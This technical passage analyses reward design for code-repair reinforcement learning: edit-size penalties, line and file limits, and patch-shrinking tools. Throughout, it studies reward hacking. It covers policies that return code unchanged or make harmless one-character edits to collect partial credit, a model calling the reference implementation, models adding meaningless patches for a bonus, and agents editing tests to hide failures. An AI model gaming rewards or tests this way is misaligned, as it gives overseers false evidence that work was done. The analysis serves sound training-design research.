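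Both exceptions came from Olmo3 7B, and none of its four differences was significant. Zhong and colleagues chose to train this model because it made the largest edits, about twice the size of the other models' edits on code by Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS. Their reward also doesn't depend on who wrote the starting code, so in practice it penalizes large edits in general.

### The two factors

The reward for each rollout is

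reward = similarity × execution

similarity = 1 / (1 + 0.33 × D_m / D_h)

execution = 0.2 × build + 0.4 × old tests + 0.4 × new tests

D_m is the size of the model's edit, calculated as before as (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1), and D_h is the same product for the developer's edit to the function. "Build" is 1 if the code compiles and 0 otherwise. "Old tests" is the pass rate on tests that the starting function passes, so it falls when an edit breaks something. "New tests" is the pass rate on tests that the starting function fails, which check the requested change.

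On hard tasks, partial credit can distinguish between rollouts that all fail at least one test. The untrained Olmo3 7B passed every test on only about 16% of the evaluation tasks, so a pass-or-fail score would often give all eight rollouts in a group a 0.

The similarity formula comes from Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), which Li and colleagues designed to stop reasoning models from writing ever longer answers. GR3 multiplies the task reward by 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group). They argue against subtracting a length penalty because a policy can then raise its reward just by writing less, even if its answers get worse. In their runs, every subtracted penalty they tried shortened answers quickly and lowered the task reward. With multiplication, the gain from brevity is proportional to the task reward, so an answer with a task reward of 0 gains nothing from being short.

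With right-or-wrong scoring, the multiplication is equivalent to penalizing length only in correct answers. With graded scores, partly correct answers also benefit from being small, in proportion to their task reward, so an output with a task reward of 0.6 gets 60% of the benefit.

Zhong and colleagues kept GR3's coefficient, α = 0.33. Li and colleagues had chosen that value for mathematics and programming problems scored as right or wrong. They used a short calibration to find the largest α at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost always earned at least the group's mean reward. For chat, where a reward model gives graded scores, they used 0.00133, about 250 times smaller. CROCODIL's execution score is also graded, but Zhong and colleagues report no calibration of their own and no results for other values.

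### When doing nothing pays

The scores below are calculated from the published formula for a task where the developer changed 40 characters in two lines, so D_h = 41 × 3 = 123.

| Output | Characters, lines changed | D_m / D_h | Similarity | Execution | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct edit, same size as the developer's | 40, 2 | 1.00 | 0.752 | 1.0 | 0.752 |
| Correct edit, 1.5 times the characters and lines | 60, 3 | 1.98 | 0.604 | 1.0 | 0.604 |
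| Correct edit, twice the characters and lines | 80, 4 | 3.29 | 0.479 | 1.0 | 0.479 |
| Correct rewrite | 400, 16 | 55.4 | 0.052 | 1.0 | 0.052 |
| Developer-sized edit that passes the old tests and half of the new ones | 40, 2 | 1.00 | 0.752 | 0.8 | 0.602 |
| Developer-sized edit that passes only the old tests | 40, 2 | 1.00 | 0.752 | 0.6 | 0.451 |
| Unchanged function that still builds | 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0.997 | 0.6 | 0.598 |

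The unchanged function earns 0.2 for building and 0.4 for passing the old tests, and loses almost nothing to the size penalty. It scores higher than a correct edit twice as large as the developer's, and about the same as an edit as large as the developer's that gets halfway to the goal.

If we treat the unchanged function's reward as exactly 0.6, a correct edit with size ratio r = D_m / D_h earns the same reward when 1 / (1 + 0.33r) = 0.6, which gives r ≈ 2.02. Leaving the function unchanged therefore earns more than a correct edit whose size product is more than about twice the developer's. Because the product multiplies characters by lines, a large edit reaches this point with only about 1.4 times as many of each as the developer's edit. With α = 0.1 instead of 0.33, the break-even ratio would be about 6.7.

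The comparison so far assumes that the model knows its edit will work. Suppose instead that a developer-sized edit succeeds with probability p and otherwise keeps the old behavior. The edit then earns more on average than doing nothing only if p is above 49%. If failed edits don't compile, p must be above 80%. Olmo3 7B's success rate was well below both thresholds on most tasks.

The developer's edit can also be a poor guide to how much change the model needs to make. Zhong and colleagues measured D_h on the developer's function, but the model edits a different version of it. For example, a pull request might swap one helper function for a faster one by changing 10 characters on one line of the developer's code. If the other version calls the helper on two lines, the shortest correct edit changes 20 characters on two lines. Its size product is 63, about 2.9 times the developer's 22, so it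 earns 0.51. Leaving the slow calls in place earns 0.59, as long as the old helper still exists and the function builds.

GRPO can make this incentive stronger. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, six edits fail to build, one is correct but twice the size of the developer's, and one returns the function unchanged. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the unchanged function has an advantage of +1.97 and the correct edit has +1.46. If the other seven rollouts all fail to build, the unchanged function has an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct edit would have, because the division cancels the size of the reward.

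*Kevin* (a 2025 project that trained models to write programs for graphics processors) saw the same effect with a different shortcut. When the smaller models could not write a correct program, some called the reference implementation instead. The developers attributed the spread of this trick to advantage normalization, since the cheating programs were probably the only ones with a positive reward. Even a stronger model under-edited in a way, combining only the simple operations and leaving the important ones in their original form. The developers then gave a reward of 0 to any program that still used the original library's operators.

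By contrast, the rewards used by Zhu and colleagues and Ke and colleagues treat unchanged buggy code like any other failed repair.

### Results on Rust functions

Zhong and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter for Olmo3 7B on 355 tasks, all starting from code written by Qwen3.5 35B. They used eight rollouts per task and went through the tasks three times in batches of 32, so the model received fewer than 40 updates. They evaluated it on separate projects, with starting code from all five models.

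The table compares seven models and model variants, with edit sizes on the same 0-to-1 scale. The counts of unchanged outputs are calculated from the published build rates.

| Author of the starting code | Tasks | Edit size, before | Edit size, after | Passes every test, before | Passes every test, after | Unchanged outputs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 603 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 16.9% | 19.1% | 92 (15%) |
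| GPT-OSS 20B | 456 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 16.2% | 18.4% | 80 (18%) |
| Olmo3 7B | 79 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 24.1% | 20.3% | 18 (23%) |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 225 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 20.0% | 25.3% | 32 (14%) |
| Haiku 4.5 | 518 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 12.4% | 20.9% | 153 (30%) |

Measured in characters, the average edit roughly halved, from 413 to 233 on code by Qwen3.5 and from 414 to 201 on code by GPT-OSS.

The model also completed more tasks when editing code from each of the other authors. Across all 1,881 tasks, the number that passed every test rose from about 304 to 380, and more than half of that gain came from Haiku's code. On the model's own code, the number fell from 19 to 16, a difference too small to mean much. Zhong and colleagues suggest unloading the adapter when the model edits its own code.

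These gains don't show that the size penalty helped the model write working code, because there is no comparison with a model trained on the execution score alone. The only baselines were the untrained model and the minimal-edit prompt mentioned earlier. Two thirds of the untrained model's edits did not compile, and a reward for building and passing tests could have improved that without a size term.

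### Checking whether the smaller edits are real

Average edit size can fall because a model does the same work with fewer changes, or because it does less of the work. Zhong and colleagues therefore also compared edits on tasks that the model solved both before and after training. A reduction remained in most cases, but it was much smaller.

| Author of the starting code | Characters changed, all tasks, before | Characters changed, all tasks, after | Characters changed, tasks solved both times, before | Characters changed, tasks solved both times, after |
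|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 413 | 233 | 93 | 74 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 414 | 201 | 157 | 106 |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 376 | 221 | 94 | 96 |

On code by Qwen3.5, the cut was 44% over all tasks and 20% on the tasks solved both times. On code by Olmo3.1, edits on those tasks grew slightly in characters but shrank on the 0-to-1 scale (from 0.24 to 0.14). The two measures can disagree because a few large edits can dominate the average in characters. The cut on Olmo3 7B's own code was larger, but that comparison covers ten or fewer tasks.

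The untrained model's edits to code written by Qwen3.5 averaged 413 characters over all tasks but only 93 on the tasks that the model solved both before and after training. So most of the overall reduction in edit size comes from tasks that it failed at least once. On those tasks, a shorter edit might be more focused or just less complete. The comparison on solved tasks can't show which, because it excludes every task where the edit failed by doing too little.

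### Unchanged functions and unfinished renames

The trained model returned the function unchanged on 375 of 1,881 tasks (19.94%). All of these outputs failed, because Zhong and colleagues had removed any task where the starting function already passed all the tests for the new behavior. They describe the unchanged outputs as the model becoming more conservative when it doesn't know how to make the requested change. They don't report how often the untrained model returned functions unchanged, so the size of the increase is unknown.

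An unchanged function doesn't always build, because the rest of the pull request may have renamed or removed something it uses. Of the 375 unchanged outputs, about 120 (32%) built. The others would have earned nothing from the execution score, so the reward of 0.6 was available on only some tasks. This may partly explain why the model didn't learn to return everything unchanged.

Even so, leaving the functions unchanged compared well with the untrained model's edits. On the same 375 tasks, about 94 of those edits built. The unchanged functions also passed slightly more of the tests on average (14.7% against 12.8%), though they completed no tasks. A model can therefore raise its build rate and average test score by leaving more functions unchanged, but it can't raise the share of tasks that pass every test this way.

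Zhong and colleagues measured the build rate separately on the tasks where the trained model changed something. On these tasks, its output still built more often than the untrained model's on code from every author except Olmo3 7B, for example 42.9% against 34.3% on code by Qwen3.5. On Olmo3 7B's own code, the two models tied. The higher build rate therefore doesn't come only from functions the trained model left unchanged.

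However, that check removes only outputs identical to the starting function. A model could still pass it by making one harmless change and skipping the rest of the task. In the 40-character example, changing one character without affecting behavior would earn 0.594, almost as much as changing nothing.

Zhong and colleagues show a failure close to this among their examples. A pull request in a Rust library renamed an error type from `LexError` to `Reject`, and the model had to update a function called `cooked_byte_string`. The untrained model replaced the name and passed. The trained model left the old name in the return type and in the error it returned. It also added a character to an unrelated list and introduced a syntax error. Zhong and colleagues say the trained model often failed to carry renames through a function, which they attribute to the similarity reward. They don't report how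 many renames it missed.

The break-even calculation doesn't fully explain this case. Once the type has a new name, a function that still uses the old one presumably can't compile, so leaving it alone would earn nothing. More likely, the model learned to edit less on tasks where doing so raised its reward, and then did the same on tasks where it didn't. A rename's size product also grows quickly with the number of places it affects. A new name in five places changes about five times as many characters on up to five times as many lines, so the product can be up to about 25 times as large. If the developer's version has the same number of uses, D_h grows too and the ratio stays near 1, but if it has fewer, the correct edit loses reward quickly.

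The penalty helped in another example, where the task was to add one case to a function that reports a processor's byte order. The untrained model also wrote a new type definition with invalid syntax, which broke the build, while the trained model added only the missing case. Training made the model better at staying within the task but worse at finishing some small tasks.

Under-editing can have causes other than a size penalty. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026), a study of 53,600 edits, found that 26% of the errors made by models fine-tuned on real developer edits involved leaving code unchanged where the developer had changed it. Prompts can have a similar effect. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents reports of bugs that had already been fixed, so the right response was to change nothing. Agents tended to change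 the code anyway. Telling them to reproduce the problem first partly helped, but then they also did nothing about problems that were only half fixed.

### Removing the reward for unchanged code

An unchanged function is valuable in CROCODIL because it earns partial credit for passing old tests. A plain pass rate would give it even more credit. If a task has 95 old tests and five new ones, an unchanged function that builds passes 95% of the tests. CROCODIL limits its execution score to 0.6 by giving each group of tests a fixed weight.

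Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *CodeLift*, using agents that work on whole codebases and no size penalty. They argue that when old tests greatly outnumber new ones, the risk of breaking an old test can outweigh the reward for progress and discourage agents from changing anything. When they trained a 30-billion-parameter model on the raw pass rate, its performance on SWE-bench Verified quickly collapsed. They name two other flaws in pass rates that may have contributed: many tests can check the same behavior, and easy tests count as much as hard ones.

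One of their alternatives takes the harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b), of the pass rates on old tests (a) and new tests (b). An unchanged function has a = 1 and b = 0, so it earns 0. This avoided the collapse, but the final model solved 34.5% of SWE-bench Verified, about the same as with a pass-or-fail reward (34.6%). Their own method, which reached 38.3%, compares the patches in each group and gives a test more weight when fewer kinds of patch pass it. A test that every patch passes gets no weight, so an unchanged function can earn credit only for old tests that other patches in the group have broken.

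A simpler option is to give unchanged outputs a reward of 0. *Harness-R1* (2026) does this when training a model to edit the software that runs an AI agent, and rewards other edits based on how well the agent then performs. In CROCODIL, the same rule would not fix the near-miss problem, since a harmless one-character change would still earn about 0.59. Giving credit for the old tests only when at least one new test passes would fix this, but it would remove much of the signal on tasks where no rollout makes any progress.

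A product reward without partial credit for failures can still lower the pass rate. Zhan and colleagues multiplied a pass-or-fail test result by edit precision, so an unchanged buggy program earned 0. Their 4-billion-parameter model passed 52.6% of tasks with an average edit of 3.3 lines, compared with 55.1% and 13.8 lines after training on tests alone. Their preferred reward, the standardized sum described earlier, produced a pass rate of 55.3% and an average edit of 3.0 lines. One likely reason is that a product can give a correct but bulky patch almost as little reward as a failure. In CROCODIL, the correct 400-character rewrite earns 0.05, and its advantage would be negative in a group with several small correct edits.

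## Limits on lines and files touched

A patch to a whole codebase can spread over many files, which the function-level penalties above don't measure. A trainer could limit that spread by reducing the reward for each line or file beyond a threshold, or by withholding the reward from any patch that exceeds a fixed limit. The trainer could also list the files that a patch may change, or discard edits to protected paths, such as the test folder, before running the tests.

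### Scoring one patch four ways

Let L be the number of lines a patch changes and F the number of files it touches. T(patch) is the test reward, which is 1 if the code passes the tests after the patch is applied and 0 if it fails.

- Allowance: reward = T(patch) × (1 − a × max(0, L − L₀) − b × max(0, F − F₀))
- Hard budget: reward = T(patch) if L ≤ L_max and F ≤ F_max, otherwise 0
- Permitted files: reward = T(patch) if every touched file is on the list, otherwise 0
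- Protected paths: reward = T(patch without its edits to protected paths)

Suppose the task is to make `retry` pause between attempts. A model changes 8 lines in `retry.py`, adds the length of the pause to a shared `settings.py` (4 lines) and writes new tests in `tests/test_retry.py` (18 lines). The patch passes and changes 30 lines in three files.

Suppose the reward falls by 0.01 for each line over 20 and by 0.1 for each file over one. The patch is ten lines and two files over, so its reward is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. A hard limit of 40 lines and one file gives it 0, and so does a list that permits edits only to `retry.py` and `settings.py`. If the trainer protects the test folder, it drops the 18 test lines, runs its own tests on the other 12 and gives the patch 1. The table shows four more variants.

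| Patch | Lines, files | Allowance | Hard budget | Permitted files | Protected paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three-file patch | 30, 3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Same files, but the pause is broken and the edited tests hide it | 30, 3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No test edits | 12, 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pause length written directly into `retry.py` | 10, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same, plus a stray edit to `billing.py` that no test catches | 14, 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

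### What each limit encourages

Under the hard budget, a one-line patch and a 40-line patch to the same file earn the same reward, so the policy has no reason to shrink a patch that already fits. Patches over the limit also all earn the same reward. If all eight rollouts for a task go over budget, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from them, even if one patch is only a line too long. The budget adds a signal only when some working patches fit and others don't. If seven of eight fit and one is a line over, GRPO with division by the standard deviation gives that one an advantage of −2.65, the same as it would give a single patch that didn't work.

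With the allowance, size differences below the threshold also don't affect the reward, but above it a 60-line patch still gets a higher reward than an 80-line one. At a penalty of 0.01 per line, a working patch to one file gets a lower reward than a failing patch once it passes 120 lines, unless the trainer caps the penalty. Multiplying by T(patch) keeps the reward for every failing patch at 0.

A file count doesn't show which files changed. In the table, the patch that edits `settings.py` and the one with the stray edit to `billing.py` both touch two files, and they get the same score under the allowance and the hard budget. Their scores differ only under the list of permitted files.

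A file limit can also lead a model to put too much code in one file. Hardcoding the pause length in `retry.py` earns the full reward, while putting it in the shared settings file, where other code could use it, loses 0.1 or the entire reward. Counting the functions and methods that a patch modifies would discourage some of this, although a model could still put everything in one long function.

Some fixes require changes to more than one file. Li and colleagues report that their BoostAPR model failed to repair a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib because it corrected a spacing calculation in `colorbar.py` but didn't pass the new parameter through `figure.py`. If the tests didn't catch the omission, a one-file limit would reward that kind of incomplete fix and give the complete fix nothing.

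A list of permitted files limits which files the model edits but not how much it changes them. A model could rewrite all of `retry.py` and still receive a reward of 1. Someone also has to write the list. If it contains only the files in the reference patch, it rules out valid fixes elsewhere, and an agent that sees which edits are refused could work out where the bug is.

Discarding edits to protected files removes the benefit of tampering without punishing it. The three-file patch is not penalized for its new tests, and the patch that hides a broken pause fails because the trainer runs the original tests. The discarded edits don't affect the reward, so the policy may keep making them.

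### Limits in published systems

No published reward for code reinforcement learning seems to count files. The closest to a per-line penalty is BoostAPR's capped size penalty, which has no penalty-free threshold and affects the policy only through a learned reward model.

A grader for GitHub Copilot comes closest to a hard line budget. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model that predicts a programmer's next edits, which may be in several places. The grader gives a reward of 0 or 1. A language model judges the quality of the suggestion, and fixed rules check other properties, including whether the code still compiles and whether the patch meets length constraints.

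The Microsoft team also tried rewarding the number of patches, which in their format are separate edits to particular places in the code. They wanted more suggestions that covered several places at once. In one version, two patches added 0.1 to the reward, three or more added 0.2, and a single patch subtracted 0.1. The bonus required a quality score of at least 0.7. Models learned to add meaningless patches, such as trivial comments, to get the bonus.

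The team compared nine models trained with some version of the bonus against nine trained without it. The median number of edits per response rose only from 1.33 to 1.41, while the median acceptance rate on past suggestions fell from 34.4% to 30.7%. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the bonus may not explain the whole drop. The team removed the bonus and left such trade-offs to the language-model judge. A penalty on the number of files would instead encourage models to merge edits that should be separate.

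Lists of permitted files exist as rules that apply while an agent works. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of agents that overstep the boundaries of their task, includes a setup where a coding agent may modify only the target file. In *FML-bench* (2026), which compares AI research agents, all agents use the same editor, which accepts changes only to the files listed for the task. The system then checks that the protected files are intact, and records and rolls back any violation. If a trainer used this kind of editor, the reward wouldn't need a term that penalizes edits to forbidden files.

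*ExecCritic* (2026) protects its tests by giving a reward of 0 to a patch that makes a forbidden change to a test, and 0.1 to a usable patch that merely fails the test chosen for training.

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train an agent on SWE-Proof, a set of real Python issues. For each issue, the agent has to submit a repository patch and a formally verified program that captures the required behavior. The trainer grades the patch with tests that the agent never sees, the same ones SWE-bench uses to decide whether an issue is resolved. In the proof half of the task, a program that alters the given specification loses 1 point and forfeits the 2-point bonus for a complete proof, so it scores below every honest attempt.

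### What repository-level rewards contain

Ma and colleagues score the patch itself by adding the share of the issue's failing tests that now pass, subtracting the share of previously passing tests that now fail, and giving a bonus for a complete fix with no breakage. No part of the reward depends on patch size. During training, their 35-billion-parameter model went from resolving 59.6% of held-out issues to resolving 72.5%.

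Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Socratic-SWE*, train a model on repair tasks that the model itself generates from its past failures. Their reward has similar parts:

reward = λ₁ × (1 if every test passes, else 0) + λ₂ × share of failing tests repaired + λ₃ × share of passing tests kept

The λs are weights. Unchanged code keeps every passing test, so it earns λ₃.

*WEAVE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces larger tasks, each combining several related pull requests, some of which depend on others. The agent submits one patch for all of them. The reward adds the share of failing tests that the patch fixes, a bonus for a full solution and a term called Graph Credit, then subtracts a penalty for regressions. Graph Credit caps the score for each pull request at the lowest score among those it depends on. If one pull request is half done and another that builds on it passes all its own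 tests, the second scores 0.5 instead of 1, which lowers the average from 0.75 to 0.5. Many of these tasks need coordinated changes to several files, so a tight file limit would make them harder to solve.

These three rewards can indirectly favor small patches. If no rollout in a group repairs any test, only the regression term can differ between rollouts, and a patch that changes nothing gets the best possible score on it. The rewards can therefore create the same pressure toward under-editing as CROCODIL's partial credit, even without a size penalty. However, the regression term does not discourage a large rewrite that breaks no tests.

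*Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a pass-or-fail test reward and adds two penalties to the advantages of the tokens in each turn, one for long responses and one for tool errors. Each can reach −0.5, but their sum can't go below −0.25, so the maximum penalty is the same for a turn with both problems as for a turn with one. The length penalty reaches its maximum for responses over 2,048 tokens. It might discourage rewriting a large file in one response, but an agent could make the same changes over several short turns.

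Company systems add other checks. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that puts the most weight on solving the task, gives failed attempts credit for the tests they pass, and uses both fixed rules and a model to assess how the agent worked.

### How large agents' patches are

An allowance has to leave room for the fixes that tasks need. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) reports that the median reference patch for its 1,510 C++ repair tasks changes three lines in one file. Three quarters of the patches change no more than seven lines, the largest changes 378, and none touches more than five files. A seven-line allowance could therefore rule out the known fix for up to a quarter of the tasks, while a 378-line allowance would do almost nothing to limit edits on a task that needs three lines. Setting the allowance separately for each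 task, for example at twice the size of the reference patch, avoids this problem but requires a reference patch for every task.

Agents often go beyond twice the reference. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, ran six agent setups, three with Claude models and three with Qwen models, on 2,487 Python tasks from five benchmarks. They counted the files, lines and callables (functions and methods) that each patch modified and compared them with the reference:

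scope ratio = log₁₀(count in the agent's patch / count in the reference patch)

A patch that modifies four files where the reference modifies two has a scope ratio of about 0.30. The ratio is 0 when both modify the same number of files, even if the files are different.

On the 1,083 tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved, the median ratios were close to 0 for three of the benchmarks. Its patches changed more lines, files and callables than the reference patches on FeatBench, whose task descriptions give no implementation hints, and fewer on FeatureBench. Comments and documentation make up about a third of FeatureBench's reference lines, which may explain part of the gap in lines but not the gaps in files and callables.

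The share of solved tasks in which the patch touched about as many files as the reference (0.8 to 1.25 times) also varied by model, at 17% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 41% for Sonnet 4.6 and 54% for Opus 4.6. For the Qwen models, roughly 60% to 70% of successful patches touched more than twice as many files as the reference, so a trainer who voided the reward above that limit would score most of their successes as failures. Some of the extra files may be harmless, since Goel and colleagues found that most of the extra lines on SWE-bench Verified were in tests and documentation. Leaving tests and documentation out of the count would make a limit less severe.

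Shayanfar and colleagues warn that their data doesn't justify any threshold for rejecting patches. Failed runs produced patches smaller than the reference more often than successful runs did, so a small patch can also be a sign of unfinished work.

### A line budget in the prompt

A trainer can also state the limit in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-14B, without any training, by adding a three-line edit budget to the repair request. The average excess edit distance fell from 0.123 to 0.024, and added cognitive complexity fell from 0.317 to 0.060. The pass rate went from 79.0% to 79.3%, a difference of one task out of 400. The budget produced the smallest edits of the four instructions they compared, though the other three had slightly higher pass rates.

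No reference patch in the benchmark touches more than two lines, so the budget always left enough room in this test. The C++ tasks would be a harder test because their median reference patch changes three lines, and the same budget could rule out the known fix for up to half of them.

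## What the penalty costs in task success

A reward that combines test results with patch size determines how many points of pass rate a policy can lose, in return for smaller patches, without lowering its average reward. This exchange rate follows from the reward's formula and differs greatly between the subtracted, gated and multiplied rewards.

### Deriving the exchange rate

Under the reward that Zhu and colleagues used, a passing repair earns 0.1 minus its excess edit distance and a failing one earns −0.2. If a policy passes a share p of its attempts, and its passing repairs have a mean excess of e, its average reward is

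p × (0.1 − e) − 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.3p − pe − 0.2

A small-edit policy with p = 0.8 and e = 0.05 gets a reward of 0.24 − 0.04 − 0.2 = 0, while a large-edit policy with p = 0.9 and e = 0.2 gets 0.27 − 0.18 − 0.2 = −0.11. The small-edit policy gets the higher reward even though it fails twice as often.

The same formula can be written as p(0.3 − e) − 0.2, so two policies earn the same reward when p(0.3 − e) is equal. For the small-edit policy this product is 0.2. A policy with an excess of 0.06 needs a pass rate of 83.3% to match it, and one with an excess of 0.1 has to pass every time. Above 0.1, no pass rate is high enough. Near the small-edit policy, a policy that adds one more needless token to a 100-token function needs a pass rate 3.3 points higher to offset the penalty.

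For the held-out results reported earlier, the formula gives −0.005 for the model trained with the full reward, −0.118 for the one trained on correctness alone, and −0.059 for the supervised model. The supervised model therefore scores well above the correctness-only model, even though it repairs 45.8% of the programs, compared with 73.5% for the correctness-only model.

Widening the gap between passing and failing rewards makes pass rate more valuable, but slowly. With a gap of 1, every working patch earns more than every broken one, yet the small-edit policy still earns more than the large-edit policy, 0.76 against 0.72 (leaving out a constant that both share). The large-edit policy earns more only if the gap is above 1.4.

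The gated reward from Ke and colleagues and the multiplied reward from Zhong and colleagues need some assumptions before they can be applied to the same two policies. For the gated reward, suppose that the eight rollouts in a group pass independently and that the penalty averages 0.025 wherever it applies. For the multiplied reward, suppose that:

- every function has 100 tokens, and the developer's edit replaces five of them on one line;
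- a replaced token is four characters long, and each changed line contains five of them;
- all passing repairs by one policy are the same size;
- failed repairs don't build, so they earn 0.

The small-edit policy then changes 40 characters on two lines, and the large-edit policy changes 100 characters on five.

| Reward | Small-edit policy (80% pass, excess 0.05) | Large-edit policy (90% pass, excess 0.2) |
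|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Subtracted penalty | 0.00 | −0.11 |
| Gated penalty | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Multiplied scores | 0.41 | 0.16 |

The gated result holds for any patch size. The penalty never reaches 0.05, so the large-edit policy earns at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 and the small-edit policy earns at most 0.8. The multiplied result depends more on the assumptions, because the size score falls quickly when characters and lines both grow. In this example, the large-edit policy would lose under the multiplied reward even with a perfect pass rate. If failed repairs built and passed the old tests, both policies would earn more, but the small-edit policy would stay well ahead (0.47 against 0.17).

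With the subtracted penalty, average reward is a good guide to what training favors, because updates that subtract only the group mean from each reward raise the expected reward on average. With the gated penalty, training can shrink patches while the average reward hardly changes, so average reward is a poor guide.

The right ranking depends on the consequences of a failed repair. If tests run before anyone reads the patch, a failed repair requires another attempt, while a bloated one takes up a reviewer's time. If failures are hard to detect, a ten-point difference in pass rate matters much more.

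### Why small averages can mislead

Most studies average edit size over passing repairs only, so the average depends on which tasks a model solves as well as on how it edits.

Suppose a test set has 50 easy tasks, where a typical working patch has an excess of 0.02, and 50 hard ones, where it has an excess of 0.2. One model solves all 100 and averages 0.11. Another writes identical patches for the easy tasks but fails every hard one, so its average over solved tasks is 0.02. The second model looks more than five times as precise, although none of its working patches is smaller than the first model's patch for the same task.

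Zhu and colleagues compare versions of Qwen2.5-Coder from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and warn that the smallest models' edit sizes cover only the few tasks those models solved. Including failed tasks would be worse, because a model that returned the broken code unchanged would have the smallest possible edit size.

Small patches can look more likely to work because hard issues tend to need longer ones. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes a software repair agent built on a 27-billion-parameter model and groups the agent's patches for SWE-bench Verified by size. The agent solved 81.7% of the issues where its patch changed one to four lines and 41.7% of those where it changed more than 100. Successful patches added a median of three lines and failed ones a median of eight. After the analysis adjusted for difficulty, using other systems' results on the same issues, patch size no longer significantly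 predicted success.

Comparing two models only on tasks that both solve, as Zhong and colleagues did, removes this problem but ignores the hard tasks.

### The argument that small edits help correctness

Ke and colleagues argue that the trade-off between edit size and task success mostly doesn't matter, because smaller edits lead to more correct repairs. A model has to find the faulty line to fix a bug with a one-line edit. It can rewrite the whole function without finding the bug, but the new version may not work. On this view, an edit penalty teaches the model to locate faults, and keeping the old code also preserves details that a rewrite would lose.

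They support this with attention maps, which show how strongly each output word draws on each input word. On the rounding function described earlier, the model trained with the edit penalty gave the buggy lines much more weight than the correctness-only model did. This is a single example, and the penalized model was copying most of the function, so its attention would follow the input closely anyway.

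Yang and colleagues provide broader evidence from supervised training, where they tested PAFT on three base models and two sets of Java bugs. PAFT raised the first-attempt pass rate over ordinary fine-tuning in every setting and made edits smaller in most. In their `break` and `continue` example, they attribute the failed repair to the extra rewriting around the fix.

The reinforcement learning results are less consistent. Zhu and colleagues found that adding the edit penalty raised the held-out pass rate, but in Ke and colleagues' results and the rerun by Zhan and colleagues, the pass rate rose in some comparisons and fell in others. A penalty clearly doesn't have to lower the pass rate on function-level bugs, but the evidence that it reliably raises the pass rate is much weaker.

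### The argument for shrinking patches afterwards

Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) studied whole codebases in *Refine After Generation* and reached a different conclusion. They argue that the methods that make repair systems stronger also make their patches larger, so it is better to let a strong system write whatever patch it can and then have another model shrink it, as their tool RECAP does.

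One study began with 28 systems from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of November 2025 and compared each system's successful patches with the developers' patches for the same issues. The median system's successful patches had 121.78% more total changes (lines added plus lines deleted), touched 13.06% more files, and added 43.99% more cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through the code. All 28 systems made more total changes than the developers, from 18% more for Agentless, which follows a fixed series of steps, to about 15,000% more for a system built on GLM 4.6.

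The extreme values are weak evidence about production code. The GLM 4.6 system edited tests or left behind bug-reproduction scripts in 320 of the 341 issues it solved. The comparison also averages percentages, and a 100-line script added to a two-line fix counts as 5,000% extra. The median system made such changes in only seven solved issues, though, so they don't explain the general pattern.

Luo and colleagues then looked for design choices that go with large patches:

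| Design | Extra total changes, with or higher | Extra total changes, without or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Revises its patch over several rounds | +406% | +96% |
| Among the 12 top-ranked systems, against the 12 lowest | +223% | +118% |
| Explicit instruction to keep patches small, against none | +209% | +191% |

The differences for revision and rank are statistically significant but modest. A random patch from a top-ranked system is larger than one from a low-ranked system about 58% of the time (Cliff's delta of 0.17, ignoring ties). The three systems that solved the most issues were all below the median for total changes. The SWE-agent framework appears on the list with five models, and its patches don't grow steadily as the models improve. It solved 168 issues with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 312 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the extra changes fell from 1,009% to 276%.

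Luo and colleagues describe these links as associations, and the systems differ in many ways. The data don't establish that repair ability makes patches grow, since strong systems can evidently write fairly compact patches. Repeated revision could still enlarge patches, because each failed attempt may leave some code behind.

### How RECAP works

RECAP takes a finished patch from another repair system, called the host. A collector gathers the issue description, the relevant code and the patch. A filter then decides whether to refine the patch. If it does, a refiner based on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model writes a shorter version.

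The refiner learned from 5,540 examples of long patches paired with short ones. Of these, 1,227 are pairs of correct solutions to programming exercises, where one solution keeps more of the original code. In another 533, the long patch is a commit that mixes a bug fix with unrelated changes, and the short patch is the fix alone. The other 3,780 are synthetic: GPT-5.2 either inflated a concise developer patch, for example by adding needless helpers and checks, or wrote a long patch from scratch. Some examples have identical inputs and outputs, to teach the refiner to leave concise patches alone.

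Training began with supervised fine-tuning on the short patches. Direct Preference Optimization followed, with the developer's patch as the preferred answer and a larger patch sampled from the fine-tuned model as the rejected one.

RECAP can refine every patch, ask a language model to judge whether refining is safe, or run the tests on the refined patch and return to the original if they fail. The table shows results for the first mode. Each cell gives the number of issues solved out of 500, with the extra total changes relative to the developer's patches in brackets.

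| Host system | Original patches | Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to shrink them | AdaPatcher | PRepair | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 254 (+18%) | 215 (+1%) | 204 (+17%) | 205 (+19%) | 258 (−10%) |
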